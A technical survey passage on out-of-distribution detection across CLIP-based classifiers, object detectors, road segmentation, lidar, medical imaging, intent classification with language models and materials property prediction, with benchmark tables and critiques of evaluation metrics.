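Suppose the ID classes are "stop sign", "give-way sign" and "no-entry sign", and the negative labels are "pizza", "lorry" and "billboard". The similarities below are invented and listed in the same order. MCM uses τ = 1 and the negative-label score uses τ = 0.01.

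| Image | Similarity to the classes | Similarity to the negative labels | MCM | Largest similarity | With negative labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign | 0.30, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 | −0.346 | −0.30 | −1.000 |
| Pizza advertisement on a lorry | 0.26, 0.19, 0.20 | 0.31, 0.28, 0.27 | −0.348 | −0.26 | −0.006 |
| Foreign warning sign | 0.24, 0.28, 0.25 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.21 | −0.341 | −0.28 | −0.999 |

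MCM ranks the advertisement as more familiar than the real stop sign. It compares each image with only three class labels, and the round red pizza in the advertisement matches "stop sign" much better than the other two. The negative labels correct this easily because one of them names what is in the picture.

Negative labels barely help detect the foreign sign, whose score is almost the same as the stop sign's. None of the labels describes it, and NegLabel by design avoids words close to the class names. A developer could add "foreign warning sign" to the list, but a label that close might also match dirty or distant ID signs. Negative labels should therefore help most with far-OOD inputs and with things that the developer can name in advance or that the word list includes.

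Learned prompts replace hand-written phrases with trained vectors, usually fitted to a few labelled images per class, while CLIP itself stays fixed. LoCoOp takes its outliers from the irrelevant regions of those same images. In a picture of a stop sign, for example, it treats the sky, trees and road as outliers and pushes their vectors away from the class texts. This is in effect outlier exposure without an outlier dataset, although backgrounds are a narrow sample of what might appear.

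Lu, Zhu and colleagues also learn negative prompts. Their method, LSA, fits a Gaussian to CLIP's image vectors for each class and uses the least likely samples as outliers, much like VOS. It then trains several negative prompts to match these outliers, using 16 real images per class. They focused particularly on covariate shift because they found that zero-shot CLIP's scores still overlapped heavily between OOD images and ID images with a changed appearance. On two ImageNet benchmarks that count such changed images as ID, they report that LSA beats existing methods by 15.26% and 18.88% on near-OOD images.

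Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, using vision transformers of the same size. Zero-shot CLIP was substantially better on far-OOD images, but results on near-OOD images were mixed. They considered it too early to draw a conclusion because most detectors do not work with zero-shot CLIP. They also trained a single linear layer on top of DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabeled images, and it did better than the conventional classifier in every comparison.

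### What counts as unfamiliar after pretraining on the web

The usual definition of OOD stops working well for CLIP. Its training data come from the web, which has many images of pizzas, lorries and foreign traffic signs, so all three images in the example are probably ID relative to that data. CLIP-based detection therefore defines an input as OOD if its correct label is not on the developer's list of class names. Adding a name to the list can change a photograph from OOD to ID without any change to the model.

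CLIP is hard to compare with other detectors because nobody has removed the OOD test classes from its web training data. Its developers have not released that data, so outsiders can't measure how much it overlaps with the test classes. Zhang and colleagues do not test outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K, partly because it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers, but they do test CLIP and DINOv2 there, as an explicit exception to the rule that models train only on ID images.

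Pretraining can expose a classifier to the classes later used to test its OOD detection. SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset for ImageNet-1K, takes its 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection often used for pretraining. A classifier pretrained on the full collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K has already learned to classify these supposedly unfamiliar classes. Its features may therefore separate them well, even if its last layer no longer has outputs for them.

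CLIP has learned what pizza looks like, which is an advantage in a car that may pass a pizza advertisement. But a good score on web photographs is weak evidence that it will detect inputs that are rare or absent on the web, such as images from a new type of sensor or a defect in a part that only one factory makes. A developer who expects such inputs needs to test on private data or on images collected after the pretraining ended. Developers also need to check the negative labels, because a word list can only cover things that already have names.

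## Object detection, segmentation and 3D perception

The detectors described so far give each image a single score. In a street scene with thirty familiar objects and one unfamiliar one, that score does not show which object is unfamiliar or where it is. *UNI-OOD* notes that most image-level detectors built on vision-language models assume one dominant object per image. Perception software in a vehicle needs a score for each object, pixel or cluster of lidar points, and the choice among these units affects what the software can miss.

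### Unknown objects with and without a box

An *object detector* is a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence. It usually produces about a thousand candidate boxes, then drops those below a confidence threshold and removes duplicates. Suppose the network was trained to detect only cars, pedestrians and other road users, and a sofa is lying on the road. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two dangerous outcomes. The network may box the sofa and label it "car", or give it no box.

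An object detector can mislabel an unfamiliar object as a known class or miss it entirely. An OOD score can catch the mislabelled object because it can be computed from the features and logits that come with the box. A missed object has no box to score, so the output is the same as for an empty road.

Ordinary training causes the missing box. Annotators label only the known classes and training treats everything else as background, so the network is penalised for boxing an unlabelled object. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) conclude that object detectors explicitly learn not to detect such objects.

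### Scoring each box with VOS or SAFE

Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors. Besides synthesising outliers during training, it computes an energy score for each box b:

S(x, b) = −log Σ_k w_k exp(z_k(x, b))

The weights w_k are learned because some classes have far more training examples than others. A small extra network then converts the energy into a probability that the box is ID. The synthetic outliers pass only through the part of the network that classifies boxes. Ilyas and colleagues point out that these outliers therefore do not train the network to propose boxes for unknown objects.

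SAFE, from Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, leaves the object detector unchanged and adds a small network that scores its boxes:

1. For each predicted box, crop the matching region from the outputs of four intermediate layers and combine the results into one vector. In these layers, batch normalisation rescales the features using statistics from the training data, so unfamiliar inputs can produce abnormally large values.
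2. Make an altered copy of every training image by moving each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the object detector's loss.
3. Train the small network to distinguish the vectors of clean objects from those of altered ones. Its output is the OOD score.

SAFE therefore needs no real outliers, but it relies on unknown objects disturbing the four layers much as the altered pixels do.

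Both papers use the same test. The ID data are either Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, or BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. The OOD images come from two general photo collections, COCO and OpenImages. Each box counts as ID or OOD according to the image it is on. The table gives the FPR95 of object detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Score | VOC vs OpenImages | VOC vs COCO | BDD100K vs OpenImages | BDD100K vs COCO |
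| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 73.1% | 71.0% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Energy | 58.7% | 56.9% | 55.0% | 60.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 54.5% | 44.5% | 47.3% |
| VOS | 51.3% | 47.5% | 35.5% | 44.3% |
| SAFE | 20.1% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% |

SAFE has a large advantage on OpenImages but hardly any with VOC as the in-distribution data and COCO as the out-of-distribution data, where its AUROC is lower than that of VOS (0.803 versus 0.887).

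### Errors in the test

The test assumes that the OOD images contain no known classes. Du and colleagues report checking this by hand, but Montoya and colleagues found people, some of them unlabelled, in the OOD images. They also found dining tables, a VOC class, in images where only the cutlery, glasses and food are labelled. Wu, He and colleagues examined the same kind of error in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2025), and the journal version (2026) reports that up to 13% of the objects in the OOD test sets belong to known classes.

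Such errors limit how low the FPR95 can go. If 13% of the "OOD" boxes surround known objects, a perfect detector set to keep 95% of known objects would accept 0.95 × 13%, or about 12%, of the supposed OOD boxes. Some differences between published methods may therefore reflect how they handle these mislabelled objects, such as people at dining tables.

A larger problem is that the calculation leaves out many OOD images. When an ordinary Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, was trained on BDD100K, it produced no box above the confidence threshold for 59% of the OpenImages test images and 45% of the COCO images. When it was trained on VOC instead, the shares were 27% and 36%. AUROC and FPR95 use only the boxes above the threshold, so neither metric gets worse when the detector misses an unknown object.

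The ID and OOD boxes also come from different datasets, so a score could do well partly by separating dashboard-camera frames from ordinary photographs. This would not help a car detect an unfamiliar object in a familiar street.

### Counting unknown objects instead of boxes

Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. The object detector draws boxes around 20 of them, and the OOD score flags 15 of those boxes. The system therefore misses 25% of the boxed objects but 85% of all the unknown objects, because the detector does not box 80 of them and the system labels another 5 as something known.

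Montoya and colleagues propose reporting the 15% as *unknown recall* and the 5% as the normalised open-set error. They also report *unknown precision*, the share of boxes flagged as unknown that contain an unknown object. An earlier study of aircraft-camera images, *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022), also lists unknown objects mistaken for background separately in its table of errors. However, the 332 unknown objects in its validation set were rendered from only three 3D models.

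Montoya and colleagues built their own benchmark by removing the known classes from the OOD images, adding new images and sorting the result by similarity to the ID data. Foxes and zebras are near-OOD for a network trained on dogs and horses. The "farther" group consists of general photographs given to a network trained on driving scenes.

On average across several object detectors, the OOD methods correctly identified about 14% of the near-OOD objects. In the farther group, this fell to about 3% for output-based scores and about 9% for feature-based scores. AUROC and FPR95 did not differ clearly between the groups.

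Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs in image classification, but far-OOD objects are harder in object detection. This is probably because a detector trained on horses but not zebras will often draw a box around a zebra, while it tends to treat an object unlike any known class as background. The detector is also more likely to give a near-OOD object a known label, such as "horse" for the zebra.

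These percentages depend on the labels and the confidence threshold. If annotators left an unknown object unlabelled, finding it counts as a mistake. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes for OOD scoring and could raise recall, but it also lets through more boxes that contain nothing of interest.

### A road-obstacle test from 2026

Ilyas and colleagues tried to teach the object detector to draw boxes around unknown objects. Their method, SynOE-OD, starts with a list from ChatGPT of 90 objects that would be unusual in a street. They use Stable Diffusion to insert these objects into real street images, either over a known object or on a free stretch of road. A second model, which finds objects from text descriptions, then checks each inserted object and corrects its box. The check is needed because Stable Diffusion sometimes fails to produce the requested object, and in 1,307 cases it replaced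 a car with another car. They then train the object detector with one extra class for all the inserted objects.

They tested it on real images of unusual objects on or near roads. The table gives the number of unknown objects found, followed by the number of false boxes. "Known classes only" is an ordinary object detector, with every box counted as unknown whatever its class.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Known classes only | VOS | SynOE-OD |
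| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

VOS found 2.9% of the objects in RoadObstacle, so even a perfect out-of-distribution score for its boxes could not have flagged the other 97.1%. SynOE-OD found 85.2%, with slightly lower average precision on known classes (40.6% against 42.2%). But half of its boxes in RoadObstacle and about three quarters of those in RoadAnomaly were false.

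Twenty of the 90 names also occur in the test sets. When Ilyas and colleagues removed these and retrained a ResNet-50 version, average precision fell by at most 1.5 points, so most of the gain does not depend on training on the same kinds of object.

The position of the obstacles probably matters more. Painting objects onto free road imitates the scenes in RoadObstacle, where small, isolated objects lie on the road ahead. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, list debris, animals, unfamiliar vehicles and road incidents among the unexpected things that vehicles meet. Many of these move, overlap with other objects or stand beside the road. RoadAnomaly, whose web images include flocks of sheep, is closer to this variety, and the best average precision on it was 29.4%, compared with 57.6% on RoadObstacle. Researchers also select test images because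 they contain obstacles, whereas most frames from a real drive contain none. False boxes would therefore make up a much larger share of the alarms in a real drive.

### A score for every pixel

*Semantic segmentation* assigns every pixel a class, such as road, pavement or car. The network computes a set of logits for each pixel, so scores such as the maximum logit apply unchanged and give one value per pixel.

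Segmentation scores every pixel, so an unfamiliar object such as a sofa cannot drop out of the output as it can in object detection. However, the network is also uncertain along the edges of ordinary objects, where a pixel could belong to a car or to the road behind it. Li, Kang and colleagues describe the many false alarms at these boundaries as a weakness of scoring each pixel separately.

Newer networks first divide the image into regions, or *masks*, and then classify each mask as a whole. Mask n gives pixel i a membership M_n(i) between 0 and 1, and has a probability P_n(k) of belonging to class k. One way to combine them is

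S(i) = 1 − max_k Σ_n P_n(k) M_n(i)

A pixel in the middle of the road might have a membership of 0.98 in a mask that is road with probability 0.97, which gives a road total of about 0.95 and a score of about 0.05. A pixel on the sofa might have a membership of 0.1 in the road mask and 0.3 in a weak mask that is car with probability 0.5. Its highest class total is at most 0.15, so its score is about 0.85. The pixel counts as unfamiliar because its total is low for every known class. A system can also accept or reject a whole mask, which avoids speckled results but loses the entire object if the mask is wrong.

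Many of the strongest methods add outlier exposure, usually by pasting objects from other photographs into street scenes. This training can harm the classification of known classes, so Residual Pattern Learning (RPL) freezes the segmentation network and trains only one added module.

### Results on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Fishyscapes consists of Static, which contains street images with objects inserted by software, and Lost & Found, which contains real photographs of small obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track with unusual objects anywhere in the scene and an obstacle track focused on small hazards on the road.

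Both benchmarks reverse the two classes' roles in FPR95, so it measures the share of *ordinary* pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Average precision (AP), the other main metric, summarises the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. These Fishyscapes results come from a comparison in *OoDDINO* (2025).

| Method | Static: AP | Static: FPR95 | Lost & Found: AP | Lost & Found: FPR95 |
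| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 26.8% | 23.3% | 40.3% | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.4% | 11.7% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| DenseHybrid | 76.2% | 4.2% | 69.8% | 5.1% |
| PEBAL | 92.1% | 1.5% | 58.8% | 4.8% |
| RPL | 92.5% | 0.9% | 70.6% | 2.5% |

PEBAL and RPL, which both use outlier exposure, detect the inserted objects much better than the real ones. One possible reason is that their training outliers were also pasted into the images, so the networks may partly respond to the pasting.

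The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, without retraining or outlier exposure. These results are about level with those of Maskomaly, an earlier method. On the obstacle track, its AP was 4.7 points higher than Maskomaly's. A version of RPL had the best overall results in that comparison.

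### Why pixel metrics mislead

When an obstacle covers little of the image, most of the pixels a detector flags can be wrong even at an FPR95 of 1%. An image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels has about two million pixels, and a distant obstacle might cover 1,000 of them. At a 95% true positive rate, the detector flags 950 pixels correctly and about 20,000 wrongly, so fewer than 5% of the flagged pixels belong to the obstacle. AUROC can also be high when precision is low. On Fishyscapes Static, maximum softmax has an AUROC of 0.931 but an AP of 26.8%.

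AP accounts for the rarity of anomalous pixels but gives large objects more weight. If an overturned lorry covers 100,000 pixels and a fallen crate covers 1,000, a detector that finds the whole lorry but misses the crate still finds 99% of the anomalous pixels.

Object-level metrics group neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and compare these with the real objects. An object counts as found (a true positive, TP) if its overlap with the flagged regions exceeds a threshold, and otherwise as missed (a false negative, FN). A flagged region that lies mostly outside the real objects is a false positive (FP). The three counts give

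F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

SegmentMeIfYouCan averages this F1 score over overlap thresholds from 25% to 75% to get F1*. In the example with one obstacle, F1 is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 if the 20,000 wrong pixels form a single patch, but 2/202 ≈ 0.01 if they form 200 separate specks. The pixel metrics may be identical in both cases, but a car that brakes for every flagged region could hardly drive in the second.

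Good pixel scores do not guarantee a usable list of obstacles. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an F1* of 48.7% on the anomaly track and 70.1% on the obstacle track for its method, VL-Anomaly. The first figure is far below the average precision (AP) of 92.8% on the same track, though the two come from different methods. In the comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, UGainS, which builds whole objects from pixel scores, had an AP of only 8.1% on RoadObstacle, against 57.6% for the best version of SynOE-OD.

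### Lidar and sensor fusion

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a *point cloud*, a set of points in three dimensions. It works in the dark and measures shape directly, but the points are sparse. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, a box half a metre wide and high would receive about 100 points at 10 metres but only 4 at 50 metres, because the number falls with the square of the distance. Four points are hardly enough to distinguish an unknown object from a known one, and if another vehicle hides part of the box, there may be none.

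Li, Kang and colleagues criticise most lidar studies for applying existing OOD scores to point clouds without accounting for their sparsity and occlusion. They also found no dedicated benchmark for lidar, although *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists a 3D anomaly dataset called Spotting the Unexpected.

Because there was no test data, one early study inserted objects from a simulator and from other datasets into real point clouds. The density of the inserted points has to match the surroundings, or a detector can learn to recognise the difference. Later researchers objected that inserted objects may also reflect the laser with the wrong intensity and lack natural occlusion, so they tested on real unknown objects from nuScenes, a large driving dataset. Another study on nuScenes gave its OOD detector the correct boxes in advance, so the study could not measure how often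 an object gets no box.

Lidar can help find objects that a detector would otherwise leave unboxed. One system in the review first removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into clusters. Each cluster is a candidate object, whatever its class, so a sofa can be a candidate even though it doesn't resemble a car. The system then computes class probabilities and an energy score for each candidate. It processed 76 frames a second on a modest graphics card. However, it could remove a very flat obstacle along with the ground, and a distant obstacle may have too few points to form a cluster.

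When a dataset contains far fewer unknown objects than known ones, a combined average can be high even when results on the unknown ones are poor. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a study of 3D object detection for vehicles, therefore reports average precision separately for known and unknown objects.

Sensor fusion combines lidar with camera images, whose dense pixels can help identify an object that the lidar represents with a few points. Comparing the two sensors' data can also help catch errors. A camera-based detector may mistake a picture of a pizza on a lorry for a real object, while the lidar shows only the flat side of the lorry. If the lidar detects a raised object where the segmentation network predicts plain road, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious. But slight errors in the sensors' alignment or timing can also cause mismatches on ordinary objects. Much of the fusion work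 in the review concerns factory inspection, where conditions are far more controlled than on a road.

### Consecutive frames

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection Across Diverse Scenarios* (Fang, 2026) names video as one of four practical conditions that most methods' idealised assumptions leave out. Video gives a detector several chances to find the same object. The object also grows in the image as a car approaches it, covering four times as many pixels when the distance halves.

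A simple rule raises an alarm only if the detector has flagged the same place in at least three of the last five frames. Suppose the detector flags a real obstacle in 70% of frames and an ordinary patch of road in 1%. If errors in different frames were independent, the rule would have an 84% chance of catching the obstacle and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm for the patch.

However, consecutive frames are far from independent. A strange reflection or a repaired stretch of road can look unfamiliar in all five frames, and an object detector that treats a sofa as background in one frame will probably do so in the next. If the errors were identical in every frame, the rule would leave both rates unchanged, at 70% and 1%. The rule also adds a delay. At ten frames a second, the fifth frame arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, by which time a car travelling at 90 km/h has covered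 10 metres.

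## Medical images, text and scientific data

Researchers developed most of the detectors described so far on photographs of everyday objects and streets. Many of the same scores can be used on medical images, text and scientific data, but the methods that do best on photographs often do badly on these.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar medical image

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that looks for ten conditions in frontal chest X-rays. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, distinguish three cases in which it should withhold a diagnosis. They call for different responses:

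- **The wrong kind of image**, such as an X-ray of a hand. The software can refuse it and ask for the right file.
- **The right body part, but taken or prepared differently**, such as a side view, a blurred picture or an image from a new scanner. Staff can repeat a blurred X-ray. A new scanner affects every patient, so the hospital needs to test the classifier on that scanner's images instead of rejecting them one by one.
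- **A disease missing from the training data.** Taking the X-ray again won't help, and the patient needs a doctor's opinion. Missing this case may be the most dangerous error, because a classifier with no output for the disease may report that it found nothing.

Cao and colleagues tested detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. When chest X-rays showed conditions absent from the training data (an enlarged heart, nodules, masses or a collapsed lung), no method was significantly more accurate than guessing across all repeated trials. Many methods did adequately detect two other kinds of out-of-distribution image among the X-rays and retinal photographs.

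### Feature distances beat output scores

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) ran 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets. They trained three classifiers. The first separates dividing cells from lookalikes in tissue slides, the second names the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. The near-OOD images include other cancer types, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC.

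| Detector | Cells | Instruments | Brains | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| SCALE | 0.557 | 0.390 | 0.843 | 0.597 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |

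The output scores failed because the classifiers were often more confident on unfamiliar images. When the instrument classifier predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for ID images and 94% for images from robotic kidney surgery on pigs. The features of the pig surgery images clustered near the grasper class, which seems to have become the default for any instrument that fitted no other class.

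The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detector's layer weights on OOD examples from the same datasets they used for testing. They warn that its results may be misleading. Lee and colleagues had tuned the weights in the same way when they first tested the detector. In the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, the detector separated cells almost perfectly when the scanner, hospital and species had all changed, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and hospital. It apparently detected the scanner more than the disease, so it would help much less with an unseen disease on a familiar scanner.

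Moderate smoke in the surgical videos was also hard to detect. It often covered only the background, and a classifier trained to identify instruments may encode little of it. Like an image of a stop sign in light mist, a smoky frame can reasonably be accepted if the classifier still labels it correctly, but the benchmark counts accepting it as a miss.

### Did the detector flag the model's failures?

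*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a network that a cancer centre had already deployed to outline the liver in CT scans. The scans came from 400 of the centre's own patients and 100 patients in an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries. Three readers rated every outline, and an outline counted as a failure if most of them thought it needed major editing.

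Only 13 of the 400 internal outlines and 5 of the 100 external ones failed. The average ratings were almost identical, at 4.47 and 4.49 out of 5, even though the external scans came from many more scanner models. A detector that flagged every external scan would have rejected 95 usable outlines to catch 5 bad ones.

The deployed system already runs five networks trained on different parts of the data, so measuring their disagreement takes little extra computation. One measure of agreement is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. If two networks each mark 1,500 ml of liver and share 1,470 ml, the coefficient is 0.98, even if the difference is a missing piece of one lobe. Bennett and colleagues therefore proposed a surface version, which measures the share of surface points that agree to within 2 mm. They set each threshold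 on another 400 patients.

| Score | Internal failures caught | Usable internal outlines flagged | External failures caught | Usable external outlines flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 0 of 5 | 40% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Dice disagreement | 11 of 13 | 23% | 5 of 5 | 24% |
| Surface disagreement | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |

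Surface disagreement caught all 18 failures, but a detector that catches 85% of failures in the long run would also catch all 18 about one time in twenty. Roughly four in five of the scans that surface disagreement flagged had usable outlines, and its false alarm rate almost doubled on external scans, although the outlines there were just as good. A doctor also had to find failures by hand to set the threshold, and the centre may have to repeat that work whenever it updates the model.

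Other clinical studies have reported excellent separation, but they were separating scans by origin. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (2026), a study of prostate MRI, model uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout separated ID from OOD scans perfectly. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.960 for a score based on class probabilities, compared with 0.910 for one based on the network's uncertainty estimates. Output scores can therefore work on medical images, at least when the network is designed to estimate its uncertainty and the researchers assemble the OOD set themselves.

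*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for cancer survival prediction. It divides scans by scanner settings and measures both how a change in settings affects the predictions and how well detectors identify it.

### Intent and topic classifiers

A banking assistant uses an *intent classifier* to assign each customer message to one of a fixed list of requests, such as "make a transfer". A request that is not on the list is OOD. Similarly, an article on a new subject is OOD for a topic classifier. CLINC150, a common test set, has 150 intents and 1,200 queries that fit none of them. Researchers also create tests by removing some classes from the training data or by taking OOD text from another dataset.

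Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, group the methods by the data that a developer has:

- **Labelled ID text and some OOD text.** The developer can add an extra class or use outlier exposure. These detectors usually perform well, but collecting OOD text is slow and expensive. People can ask for an endless variety of things, so a small sample may bias the detector towards the requests it happens to contain.
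- **Labelled ID text only.** Most research assumes this setting. The developer can score the classifier's outputs or features, or make artificial OOD sentences by replacing key words. "I would like to make a transfer" might become "I would like to make a sandwich". This is easier with text than with images, because sentences consist of separate words that a program can swap.
- **Unlabelled ID text only.** This suits tasks without classes, but researchers have rarely studied it for text.

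Whether text is out-of-distribution can also depend on context. "Yes, the second one" may be an ordinary reply or make no sense, depending on the previous message, so a detector for conversations needs more than one turn as input.

### What large language models change

A language model turns a sentence into a vector, its *embedding*, and a detector can measure distances between embeddings as it does between image features. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. When the OOD sentences came from a different dataset, distances between embeddings gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 without fine-tuning.

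A harder test used half of the banking intents in CLINC150 as ID data and the other half as OOD data. The table gives AUROC and includes RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, for comparison.

| Model | Cosine distance | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| LLaMA-65B, no fine-tuning | 0.956 | 0.951 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
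| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.670 | 0.717 |

The output scores improve greatly with fine-tuning because they use the probability that the model's answer begins with the name of a known class. A model that has not been given the list of classes is unlikely to answer with one of those names.

Cosine distance also needs very little data. With one labelled example per class, it scored 0.905 on the banking test, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5 because one example isn't enough to estimate how a class varies. Even the fine-tuned LLaMA confused similar classes, for example misclassifying "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance.

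Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage to the directions of its embeddings. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 sentences is 0.47 in LLaMA-7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa, whose vectors all point in almost the same direction. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC depends on the ranking of the distances, not their size. RoBERTa without fine-tuning also reached an AUROC of 0.998 with cosine distance when newsgroup posts were the ID data.

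Another approach compares two language models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, apply to text the likelihood ratio used for images. The general model is a pretrained language model and the ID model is the same model fine-tuned on the ID data, so both often exist already. Fine-tuning on banking messages should raise the likelihood of another banking message much more than that of a recipe.

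In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use a small embedding model, which takes less compute to run than a large one. They learn boundaries around several clusters of ID embeddings and reject any message outside them. They report better results than the methods they compared it with on CLINC150 and two other intent datasets.

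Some detectors average the embeddings of all the tokens (words or parts of words), and unusual values can cancel out in the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses the individual tokens instead. It reduced the FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% for a summarisation task, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% for English-French translation. In these tasks the model writes text instead of choosing a class, and an early error can affect everything it writes afterwards.

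### Why regression has no class probabilities

A *regression* model predicts a quantity, such as the refractive index of a crystal. A prediction of 2.4 doesn't show whether the crystal resembles those in the training data. Unlike a classifier, the model has no class probabilities that could indicate uncertainty.

Scores designed for classifiers are poorly suited to a model whose only output, z, is a crystal's predicted refractive index. The softmax probability is exp(z)/exp(z) = 1 for every input. The energy score is −log exp(z) = −z, which would flag every crystal with a low predicted refractive index. ViM loses its logit term for the same reason and keeps only the residual.

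An out-of-distribution score can still be computed from a regression model's features, but these are structured differently from a classifier's. A classifier has to separate its classes, whereas a regression model can place a salt and a metal close together if they have the same value of the predicted property. Ensembles can also be used, since their models may predict different numbers for the same input.

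### The MOOD benchmark for materials

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 post-hoc detectors on *graph neural networks* that predict properties of materials. These networks treat a crystal as a set of atoms linked to their neighbours. Yu and colleagues used five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials, such as by whether they contain oxygen or have a cubic structure. For each division, they trained on most of the larger group and treated the smaller group as OOD. They left out very small groups, which gave 264 settings, and repeated most of these with three training runs.

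Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5). The best, cosine similarity, averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.513 and ViM averaged 0.509.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, on the network's features and the correct ID and OOD labels. The probe cannot serve as a detector, because nobody has those labels for future inputs. But if it separates the two groups where the detectors fail, the features contain the information and the detectors don't use it properly (a *method bottleneck*). If the probe fails too, the network has probably discarded the information, at least in any form the probe could use (an *encoder bottleneck*). A more flexible, nonlinear probe gave nearly the same results.

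| Property | Linear probe | Average of 15 detectors | Cosine | Bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder |

A property gets the method label only if the probe's AUROC is at least 0.55 and exceeds the average detector's by at least 0.05. The probe leads cosine alone by only 0.031 and 0.040, so neither property would qualify under that comparison. The probe's performance also varied widely across settings. For refractive index and shear modulus, it did significantly better than chance in only 27% to 29% of settings, but in some of them it separated the groups almost perfectly.

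The two moduli measure stiffness, and their datasets have the same size and the same 15 divisions, yet the probe finds a signal for only one of them. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from coarse properties such as density and average bond stiffness, so it need not retain details of composition. That is plausible, but the result is still surprising. The predicted bulk modulus is normally a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe should be able to recover it. Halides tend to be softer than other materials, which should give the probe some signal. The experiment is worth repeating by another group.

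Detection matters most where predictions get worse on OOD data, which happened in 153 of the 264 settings. In one of them, a network predicting refractive index had an average error of 0.49 on ID materials and 1.56 on halides. Across these 153 settings, cosine's AUROC rose by about 0.18 for each doubling of the ratio between OOD and ID error, and the size of the error gap explained 45% of the variation in its AUROC. Its average AUROC was still only 0.549.

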